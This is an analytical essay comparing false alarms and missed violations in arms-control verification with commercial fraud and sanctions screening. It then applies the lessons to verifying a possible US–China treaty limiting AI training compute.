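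In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the Soviet readings needed a correction. It recommended about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it would not underestimate Soviet tests. The panel in effect accepted more false alarms to avoid missing violations.

To illustrate the effect of this choice, suppose uncorrected readings are too high by a factor of three on average, and random error leaves 95% of readings within a factor of two of that average. Seismologists apply the correction on a logarithmic scale, so applying half of it leaves the readings too high by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

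| True size of the test | Chance of a reading above 150 kilotons, full correction | Same chance, half correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons (legal) | 13% | 66% |
| 150 kilotons (legal) | 50% | 94% |
| 200 kilotons (violation) | 79% | 99% |
| 300 kilotons (violation) | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

Applying half the correction would catch nearly every violation but also flag two-thirds of legal 100-kiloton tests. Even the full correction would flag half of all tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, so a single reading above the limit is weak evidence of a breach.

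President Carter's officials protested to Moscow privately. From 1981 to 1990, US officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" nuclear testing violations, although a series of technical reviews found no basis for the charge. *Presidential Report to the Congress* is an inside account of the dispute by Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987. That year the agencies split three to three. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, but President Reagan sided with the arms-control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office, which did.

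In 1988 the director of the arms-control agency told Congress that the United States considered a Soviet violation likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating American uncertainty as evidence against the Soviet Union.

Also in 1988, each country let the other's scientists attend a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Americans measured the yield with a buried cable, about ten metres from the explosion, that the shock wave crushes as it spreads. According to Hafemeister, the measurements in Kazakhstan finally led US officials to drop the charge in 1990. At the Nevada explosion, the same method gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons. US officials insisted that the true figure was below 150, and they may well have been right, since the method could be wrong by 30%. But by the standard they had applied to Soviet tests, these readings meant that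 the United States had probably broken the treaty.

Some critics rejected the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that after Washington cut its estimates, the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests and again appeared to exceed the limit. Larger tests would not prove a violation, because a state that had been testing below the 150-kiloton limit could legally increase its tests to that size. Soviet scientists later published the sizes of many tests, and the figures matched readings from a station in Norway to within 30%, though analysts could compare only four explosions.

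The false charge lasted about 13 years, from Carter's protests to 1990. Van Der Vink and Paine argue that it helped delay a ban on all nuclear tests, and the two countries carried out about 500 underground explosions in the meantime. But Van Der Vink and Paine also conclude that the main obstacle was that several US administrations did not want to stop testing. The accusation may therefore have resulted from that opposition as much as it caused delay. The charge did not prevent the two governments from signing the INF Treaty in 1987, and the dispute led them to accept on-site measurements they might otherwise have refused.

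### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismographs recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Eleven months earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. On 18 August the CIA alerted senior US officials that Russia had probably carried out a test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and by the end of the month the US government had publicly described an event with "explosive characteristics", as the Arms Control Association reported.

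The officials had some reason to be suspicious. As Smith reported in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (1997), satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground at the site, with cables leading to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. Russia later explained that it had been doing weapons experiments without a nuclear explosion, which the treaty allows.

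But within about an hour of the tremor, computers at an international data centre in Virginia had placed it at sea, more than 60 miles from the island. The CIA's committee threw out the signals from two stations it considered badly calibrated and concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this qualification and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, 1997) is more favourable to the CIA. It reports that the data centre's own first analysis allowed for a location on land and found signals like those of an explosion.

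Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, explained why the tremor was an earthquake. Earthquakes produce stronger shear waves, relative to compression waves, than explosions do, and a station in northern Finland had recorded that pattern. The two kinds of wave also arrived about eight seconds further apart than after a 1990 nuclear test, so the tremor was roughly 80 km further from the station than the test. A weaker tremor followed four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. A later study, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, placed the first tremor more than 100 km from the test site.

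Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor was offshore, and the CIA's committee agreed in early September, but in mid-October a White House official still thought it was probably an explosion. On 4 November, 11 weeks after the alert, the CIA published an independent panel's finding that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear, although the panel could not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) pointed out that the location had been strong evidence of an earthquake well before then.

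Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reported that a Russian spokesman suggested a link between the accusation and the US Senate's coming debate on the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists predicted that the tremor would play a key role in arguments over whether anyone could verify the treaty, and Richards and Kim found that some people were already using it that way. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but senators also had other objections, such as doubts about the reliability of ageing US warheads. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 despite the false charge.

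Similar alarms would be likely under any test ban. Smith reported that the planned global network would have to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If only one in a thousand looked as suspicious as the one in the Kara Sea, governments would face 20 such episodes a year.

### Iraq, before 1991 and in 2003

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s, including its main research centre near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraq secretly built uranium enrichment equipment, some of it in buildings at that centre that the inspectors did not visit. Other governments learned the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors gained almost unlimited access. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, lists the failure to detect Iraq's weapons programmes as an exception to verification's generally successful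 record.

The failure to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme for about ten years did little direct harm, mainly because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The war interrupted the programme before Iraq had produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

This experience made the opposite error more likely. Governments now knew that Iraq had hidden a large programme from inspectors, so when later inspectors found nothing, many officials suspected that Iraq had become better at hiding things. A failed search can do little to change the mind of an official who is already confident. If an official is 90% sure that a state has hidden weapons, and inspectors had a 20% chance of finding any that existed, then by Bayes' theorem the official should still be 88% sure after they find nothing. Even if inspectors had an 80% chance, the official should still be 64% sure.

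In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One source, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, had described mobile biological-weapons laboratories that did not exist. UN and IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November and found neither weapons stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In 2004 the coalition's own search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Ifft recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, even though such missiles are hard to hide.

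Correcting the intelligence error took about two years, though much of the evidence needed was available before the invasion of Iraq. Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. Some leaders might have wanted to invade anyway, so the error was not the only cause of these deaths.

### An anthrax leak and a cruise missile

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union went on developing the weapons it prohibits. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ifft notes that the leak exposed the illegal production. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site, and the programme continued through the 1980s. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president,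 acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, 13 years after the leak.

Washington had much better evidence about Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. The INF Treaty allowed tests of sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain the US case. Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range beyond 500 km, where the treaty's ban began. It had then tested the missile over shorter distances from the mobile launcher it later used for deployment. If both tests used the same missile, Russia had broken the treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence.

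The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014, but named the missile only in late 2017 and first publicly described the violation in November 2018. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. Podvig and Woolf think the evidence was probably convincing, but that keeping it secret made a settlement harder because the two sides never agreed on the basic facts. Russia had deployed the missile by the time the treaty ended in August 2019.

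Faster action might not have saved the treaty, because Russia had long had reservations about it and the first Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general. The dispute also did damage beyond the treaty. Some of Obama's officials understood that no new arms-control initiative would win enough support at home until the dispute was resolved.

### Which errors cost more?

| Error | Time to correction or admission | Documented cost | Possible or alleged cost |
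|---|---|---|---|
| False: Soviet tests above 150 kilotons | About 13 years | Soviet protests, and years of talks about measurement | Delay to a complete test ban |
| False: Russian nuclear test in 1997 | 11 weeks | Russian protests and a demand for an apology | Fewer Senate votes for the test ban |
| False: Iraqi weapons in 2002–03 | About 2 years | A war with more than 100,000 deaths | Less trust in later warnings |
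| Missed: Iraq's nuclear programme | About 10 years | Loss of confidence in inspections | A nuclear-armed Iraq |
| Missed: Soviet biological weapons | 13 years after the leak | More than 60 deaths from one leak | Use of the weapons in war |
| Slow response: 9M729 missile | 6 years | A banned missile in service and the end of the INF Treaty | Less arms control in general |

The record offers only modest evidence that false accusations in themselves damage diplomatic relations. The two disputes over nuclear tests caused protests and bad feeling, but any larger harm is hard to prove. True accusations also cause protests. Moscow denied violations in Sverdlovsk and at the Krasnoyarsk radar, where it had broken its promises, as firmly as it denied the false charges about nuclear tests. An accuser can therefore learn almost nothing about guilt from a denial, and much of the diplomatic damage from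 an accusation occurs whether or not it is true.

False accusations have led to far more deaths than missed violations, but only because of the invasion of Iraq. Without the invasion, the missed violations would look worse, since a hidden weapons programme and a lost treaty matter more than a demand for an apology. Missed violations could also have done much more harm than has been documented, because Iraq might have completed a bomb. These cases are a biased sample too, because they leave out undiscovered violations and any false alarms that officials settled quietly.

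Some misses are minor. US intelligence did not know until 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. It found out when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its own. The 72 missiles equaled about 4% of the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed, and the United States pressed for them to be destroyed but stayed in the treaty.

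The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how a government responds, which can be anything from asking a private question to launching an invasion. A treaty can therefore tolerate more false alarms if it gives governments a way to respond that is much milder than an accusation.

### Asking in private

Under each of their main treaties, the US and Soviet negotiators set up a joint commission where either side could raise a concern in private. In 1973 US satellites found about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields, which could have been a large violation of the first SALT agreement. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the Soviets said the silos were launch-control centres. After further discussions and its own review of the intelligence, the United States closed the matter in early 1977, nearly four years after the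 discovery, and the agreement survived.

The commission also handled real breaches. In 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers and admitted this before the Americans could complain. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed not to begin sea trials of any more missile submarines until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviet Union had kept both promises.

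The INF Treaty required the Soviets to move missiles and their launchers separately, but Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers almost 200 times. They changed the practice after talks in the treaty's commission. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets also refused to let US inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory, and allowed it again once the Americans changed their procedures. Hafemeister considers these breaches mostly sloppiness or disagreement over procedure. Publicly accusing the Soviets each time would have done more harm than the breaches did.

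The commissions meet in private, so outsiders cannot count how many questions they have settled. Podvig and Woolf describe many technical issues that START's commission resolved, but they stress that the commission worked because both governments wanted a solution. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took much longer to settle. The United States raised it in the ABM Treaty's commission in 1983, and the Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in 1989, after US officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might otherwise reject START. Leebaert's complaint in 1987 that Moscow had faced almost no consequences for the radar was therefore premature.

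Governments can also use a commission to overlook a breach. START prohibited adding warheads to existing types of missile, but in 2007 Russia tested a single-warhead missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different from the old one, so the commission agreed that Russia would paint a mark on the launcher and attach a red box to the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf note that the change let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have, so it was arguably a militarily significant violation, but the United States apparently chose not to treat it as one.

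The two governments hardly used their commission in the dispute over the 9M729 missile. It first met to discuss the missile in late 2016, more than three years after the United States raised the matter through other channels. By then the United States wanted Russia to admit a violation, and Russia claimed not to know exactly what it was being asked to admit.

### Inspections on request

Routine inspections imply no accusation, because the treaty provides for them whether or not anyone suspects a breach. New START, for example, allowed each side up to 18 a year, and a government could send inspectors to a declared base it was worried about without giving its reasons. In a challenge inspection, by contrast, one state asks inspectors to investigate a specific suspicion about another. Governments have rarely used this option, according to Ifft's figures.

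| Type of inspection | Number by January 2014 |
|---|---|
| All inspections under the INF Treaty | More than 850 |
| All inspections under START | More than 1,100 |
| All inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | More than 5,000 |
| Challenge inspections under START | None |
| Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | None |
| Inspections under the test-ban treaty | None, because the treaty is not in force |

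The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it easy to obtain a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so it is enough for 11 members not to vote against it. Yet no government had ever asked for one, which suggests that the voting rule was not the main obstacle. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Ifft wants governments to see these requests as a way to resolve doubts, and not necessarily as accusations. That will be difficult while requests are so rare, because an unusual request looks like a serious charge.

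The test-ban treaty makes it harder to start an inspection. A state can first ask another to explain a suspicious event, and the other must answer within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state can request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must vote for it, so 22 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining. The council has four days to decide, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

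In August 1997 this rule would probably have been a useful second check. The United States, Norway and Finland asked Russia for an explanation through ordinary diplomatic channels, and Norway's scientists had placed the tremor at sea within five days. Council members who knew this would have had good reason to vote no. An inspection at the coordinates in the CIA's alert would have missed the site of the tremor, which was over 100 km away, because the treaty limits an inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across.

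The council could also block a justified inspection, because its members are governments with allies and trading partners to consider. A state accused of a secret test would need to persuade 22 of them to abstain, which may be easier than persuading them of its innocence. Some governments also pass up cheaper ways to prevent an alarm. Before the Kara Sea dispute, arms-control groups suggested that the United States let foreign observers watch its non-nuclear weapons experiments in Nevada, which resembled the Russian ones. A senior Pentagon official rejected the idea as unnecessary, poor value and imprudent.

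## Why do the two standards differ?

The two standards differ mainly because a missed treaty violation can do far more harm than a missed fraud or spam message. Card issuers and email providers lose little from each miss, spread the losses over millions of cases, and can correct many of the cases where they block a legitimate payment or message. A party to a treaty faces one capable opponent, and a single missed violation may leave it unable to respond and threaten its survival.

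| Feature | Card payments and email | Arms-control treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from misses | Small, and roughly proportional to the number of misses | Slight below a threshold, then severe |
| Who bears them | Businesses and customers, who can often absorb or insure the loss | The other state, which no insurer can compensate |
| Feedback on errors | Thousands of disputes and complaints a day | A few cases in decades |
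| Effect of a wrong flag | A refused payment or a misfiled message | A suspicion that may become a public accusation |
| Violators | Many, with limited means | One state, with its own laboratories and intelligence services |

### Losses that add up and losses that do not

A thousand frauds of $64 cost about a thousand times as much as one, so an issuer can set its budget for fraud losses as an average, such as 10 basis points of spending. A large merchant would hardly care whether it always lost $30 on a certain kind of order or had a 10% chance of losing $300. But an average can mislead a treaty verifier. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 300 extra warheads would be militarily significant. One monitoring system always misses a breach of 30 warheads, and another has a 10% chance of missing a breach of 300. Both miss 30 warheads on average, but only the second can miss a significant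 violation.

Small, frequent losses are also easy to price. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), a study of instant bank transfers, puts the average fraudulent card payment in Europe at between €45 and €73. If a merchant accepts a million orders a year and loses €60 to fraud on one in every thousand, it can expect to lose €60,000 a year. If the frauds are independent, chance will rarely move that total by more than about 6%, so the merchant can cover its losses by adding six cents to each order. McKenzie notes that merchants can buy insurance against chargebacks, although most absorb the cost.

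Frauds are not always independent, since one theft of card data can lead to thousands of them. But the losses are in money, which a bank can hold in reserve. A state has only a few treaty partners, and it either suffers a significant violation or it doesn't. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the state loses nothing in most years, rather than 1% of the damage every year, but in a bad year it may lose something that money cannot replace.

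### Learning from errors

Estimating a system's detection probability to within ten percentage points requires about 100 violations with known outcomes. At the fraud rate on the main US debit networks, an issuer with a million payments a day lets through 100 frauds in about two hours, though it may be weeks before the disputes arrive.

The IAEA reported in 1983 that in 20 years of inspections it had never concluded that a state had diverted nuclear material. It had told its governing board only twice that it could not rule out diversion, and both cases were later settled. One would expect this record if every state had complied, but also if some had cheated and the inspectors had missed it.

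A bank can therefore adjust its threshold after seeing the results, while an arms-control agency has to rely much more on theory and tests. Tests can help a good deal. For example, researchers have removed plates from reactor fuel to see whether an instrument would detect the change. But test designers can include only the cheating methods they have thought of.

### One opponent who can choose where to cheat

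*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a rational state will cheat where inspectors are least likely to catch it. The whole system's detection probability is then roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting a violation on each of five routes and a 20% chance on a sixth route. The average is 78%, but a state that knows the figures will take the sixth route and face only a 20% chance of detection. This assumes that the routes are equally useful to the violator. If the sixth is much slower or more expensive, the state may accept a greater risk on another route.

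Criminals look for weak points too, which may be one reason card fraud is more common online than in shops. But they often find them by trial and error, and their attempts give card issuers evidence they can use to fix those weak points. A state can prepare in private. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a state could test its attacks on a copy of the monitoring equipment. It would then use only the ones that worked reliably, so the verifier might see no failed attempts to learn from.

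### How much detection deters a violator

A state that cannot absorb a miss needs its rival not to cheat in the first place. The condition from Listner and colleagues' model of nuclear inspections applies here too. Leaving aside false alarms, a detection probability p deters the rival when

p > G / (G + L),

where G is its gain from an undetected violation and L its loss if inspectors catch it. The required detection probability depends on how the gain compares with the loss.

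| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 | 98.9% |

Many card criminals are close to the bottom row. Suppose a thief pays $1 for stolen card details and uses them to order goods worth $64. The thief gains $63 if the issuer approves the payment and loses $1 if it doesn't. Unless there is a real risk of arrest, the issuer would have to stop more than 98% of such attempts to make them unprofitable. Issuers therefore tolerate constant attempts and use detection mainly to limit losses. A government usually has more to lose than a card thief, so a much lower probability of detection may deter it.

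Even so, a detection probability that deters cheating may give little protection if deterrence fails. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, a detection probability just above 20% should deter a state, but one that misjudged its chances and cheated anyway would succeed almost 80% of the time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) found a similar gap in a model of two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. In one example, a 32% chance of detection in time to respond deters a secret advance, but a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A verifier that also wants to limit the chance of such a success needs more monitoring.

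The verifier must also estimate the gain and loss as the rival's leaders see them. Suppose it assumes a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, and provides a 30% chance of detection to be safe. If the leaders actually value the gain at 30, deterring them would take a chance of more than 43%. Deterring leaders who like risk, or who expect to lose power anyway, may take a higher chance than the formula suggests.

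### When no penalty can follow

The condition holds only if a state loses its gain when inspectors catch it. If the state keeps the gain and also suffers the penalty, cheating is worth G − p × L, and detection deters only when p is greater than G / L. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the required detection probability rises from 20% to 25%. With a gain of 90 and a penalty of 10, no detection probability is high enough, because a state that was certain to be caught would still have a net gain of 80.

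A large gain can also shrink the penalty, because a state that has won a decisive military advantage may be able to ignore sanctions or threaten the governments that would impose them. As the penalty approaches zero, the detection probability required to deter cheating approaches 100%.

Detecting an arms-control violation helps deter it only if detection comes before the violation becomes decisive. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a violation eventually but a 30% chance of finding it in time, the figure that matters for deterrence is 30%. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret advance in time responds by restarting its own development, which makes sense only while it can still recover its position. Card issuers don't face this problem, because a thief who gets away with one purchase gains no power to stop the bank from blocking the next.

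Even when a penalty is possible, other states may not impose it. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that expected no effective sanctions. It also observed that governments are very reluctant to specify penalties in advance. If governments respond to only half of detected violations, and the violator keeps its gain the rest of the time, the required detection probability doubles. The 20% in the table becomes 40%, and the 90% becomes 180%, which is impossible.

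Choosing a rule for when to respond involves the same trade-off as setting a detector's threshold. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate against an attack. Requiring fewer votes makes the threat more credible but also makes mistaken retaliation more likely. Suppose each of four members independently votes to respond to 80% of real violations and 10% of false alarms. If two votes are enough, the alliance responds to 97% of real violations and 5% of false alarms. If all four must agree, it responds to almost no false alarms but only 41% of real violations.

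Treaty designers can also try to reduce the gain from breaking an AI agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses building verification into AI hardware, argues that verification does this by making it harder for a violator to build up a large lead. If the loss stays at 10, cutting the gain from 90 to 10 lowers the required detection probability from 90% to 50%. This works only if monitoring can catch or slow the violator while its lead is still small.

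### Cheaters who have to stay hidden

Cryptographers have a formal model of an opponent that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. They study how parties who distrust each other can compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private data. Designers traditionally assumed either that dishonest parties would follow the rules but try to learn the others' data, or that they would do anything. Guarding only against snooping takes little computation but gives weak protection, while guarding against any behavior takes much more.

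Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a middle case: a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. They believed this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, for whom being caught would be too embarrassing. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor, so some attempts may still succeed.

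Random checks provide much of this protection. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the program for the computation. The other party chooses all but one at random, opens them to check that they are correct, and uses the remaining one. If the first party tampers with one of ten copies, the other party misses the tampering only if it leaves that copy unopened, a 1 in 10 chance. Together with a similar safeguard for the private data, three copies give a deterrence factor of 50% and ten give about 90%.

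Cankaya applies this idea to a treaty on AI. An attacker who doesn't mind exposure can try again after every failure, but one who has to stay hidden must succeed every time. Inspectors can therefore check a small random sample of the computing jobs in a data centre. If they check 1% of jobs and always recognise a forbidden one, they have a 95% chance of catching a violator that needs 300 forbidden jobs, but only a 1% chance of catching one that needs a single forbidden job.

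The model depends on several assumptions that may not hold between states. The most basic is that exposure harms the cheater, but a state that expects a decisive advantage may not care who finds out once it has that advantage. Aumann and Lindell's strongest version also ensures that a cheater who is caught learns nothing from the attempt. They compare the weaker version, which lacks this guarantee, to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

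Aumann and Lindell also require that the system have only a negligible chance of accusing an honest party. Otherwise a guilty party could blame a fault in the protocol. A crashed computer might look like cheating, but they argue that a crash is a poor excuse because an honest party can save its work to disk and resume.

Treaty monitoring is unlikely to be so accurate. Cankaya notes that a record may fail to match because someone tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software made a mistake. The agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse weakens deterrence. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. The paper leaves open how to design that procedure so that both sides accept it.

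Finally, the honest parties must agree on who cheated, or they cannot punish anyone. In the original model, they cannot prove the cheating to an outsider. *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012) added a certificate that the victim can publish without revealing its own data and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that because cheaters fear public humiliation, a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter them. Governments seldom have evidence like this. The United States never released its evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile, so outsiders had to decide whether to believe the accusation.

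### A hard case: screening for sanctions

Banks' sanctions checks are an exception to the contrast between tolerant businesses and strict treaties. EU law forbids banks to make funds available, directly or indirectly, to anyone on a sanctions list, with no allowance for a small percentage of misses like the one in card networks' fraud limits.

In much of Europe, the payer's and payee's banks each use software to compare both names with sanctions lists. The software also flags partial matches, for example at 85% similarity, because names have variant spellings and the lists are incomplete. Banks told the European Commission that as many as 99.8% of the flagged payments, or 499 of every 500, had nothing to do with anyone under sanctions. This is the banks' own estimate, and they had an interest in showing that the checks were a burden.

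How a bank handles a flagged payment depends on how much time it has. An ordinary transfer can wait while staff check the match, and banks end up rejecting almost none. An instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds, so the bank rejects every one that is flagged. In 11 replies, banks reported rejecting between 0.4% and 9.4% of instant payments between EU countries, with an average of 3.5%. If that average held for all of the roughly 15 million such payments a year, banks would reject about 525,000, of which only about 1,000 involved someone under sanctions.

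Under the cost rule, refusing a payment with a 0.2% chance of being a violation makes sense only if a miss is at least 499 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Few merchants would accept that ratio. But an ordinary transfer doesn't require that judgment, because staff can usually determine whether it is a violation without refusing the payment or accusing anyone. This second check explains only part of the difference in rejection rates, since banks in some countries screen domestic transfers by checking their customer lists instead.

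The Commission proposed extending that method to all instant payments in euros. Each bank would check its own customers against the lists every day instead of screening each payment. That would mean far fewer checks, and a bank that had cleared a customer once would not need to stop every payment to someone with a similar name. The Commission estimated savings of €5.5 billion to €7.6 billion a year, mostly in staff time, so even private false alarms can be expensive.

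An organisation can treat every miss as unacceptable and still tolerate a very high share of false alarms, as in sanctions screening, provided it can resolve them privately and with little effort. IAEA inspectors do something similar when they trace an anomaly to a printing error before reporting it. The comparison is limited because a bank can hold a suspicious payment until the customer explains it, while a state can refuse to answer and continue its programme. A strict rule also doesn't catch everything. A person under sanctions who uses a friend's account may match no name on the list, and the bank may never find out.

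### Differences of kind and of degree

The differences between commercial and treaty monitoring are large, but they are differences of degree. Designers can narrow several of them by staging mock violations to make up for scarce feedback, strengthening the weakest checks against a capable opponent, and settling doubts in private before anyone makes an accusation.

A successful treaty violation differs in kind from commercial fraud because it can destroy the victim's ability to punish it or repair the damage. A large enough fraud can bankrupt a bank, but the bank's creditors can still go to court and the police can still pursue the thief. No court or police force has comparable authority over powerful states, so a state that can no longer respond to a violation may have nobody to turn to.

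Few of the violations described in the previous sections went that far. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile left the United States fully able to respond, even if it did so slowly. For breaches like these, a verifier can use the deterrence condition to set a detection probability well below 100%, much as a business accepts some fraud. For a breach that could become decisive, it has to detect the preparations while a response is still possible. To keep the chance of a miss small, it may need to ask private questions on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms at that stage.

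## How large a breach of an AI limit would matter, and how soon?

No treaty limits how much compute the United States or China may use to train AI, so negotiators would have to decide how large a breach matters. One detailed draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A state with 1,000 hidden chips could reach that limit in about 12 days, so if a response took six days, the verifier would have about six days to detect the run.

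### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share. Trump did not want to go much further, saying that the United States was ahead by "at least a year" and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

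The November meetings added promises but few details. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would contain,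 when they would be ready or how they would apply.

Neither government appears to have announced any way to check the other's compliance. The promise about military operations would be especially hard to verify, because satellite images can show an operation but not who approved it.

### What a treaty might prohibit

Researchers have proposed rules on AI training, deployment and chips. The most specific numbers are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper contains the full draft text of an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would measure training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would measure groups of chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, so a chip four times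 as fast would count as four H100s.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Ban above 10^24 operations | Slightly below the scale of strong models in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Ban above 10^23 | Prevents large changes to powerful models that anyone can already download |
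| Medium-sized training runs | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Hobbyists would not reach this by accident, and smaller models have so far seemed harmless |
| Keeping chips outside declared sites | No cluster larger than 16 H100s | Few individuals own this many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025), and a lower limit would be harder to enforce |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. They set the limits low because they fear that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, and because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A government that worried mainly about cyberattacks or losing business would probably choose higher limits.

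Other proposals are less specific. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments will agree on some limit for training, and consider how to verify compliance. The inspected state would have to show that its data centres had too little unexplained chip time for a forbidden run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It sets that scale so that inspectors could oversee the most advanced models without intruding on smaller projects. But 2,000 H100s running for two months could perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft agreement. Monitoring built for the larger scale could therefore miss a serious breach of that limit.

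The same paper gives the example of a deployment rule that would require developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely. A breach of this rule could do harm on the first day, and nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copied it. The verifier would therefore need to confirm the tests before release.

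Secret use of a model inside a government or company is harder to notice than a public release. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably too weak for such use to speed up dangerous research very much. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so negotiators could not rely on that judgment today.

### A significant quantity of compute

Nuclear inspectors plan around the amount of material needed for one bomb. The equivalent for AI would be the number of operations needed to train a model that could change another state's security.

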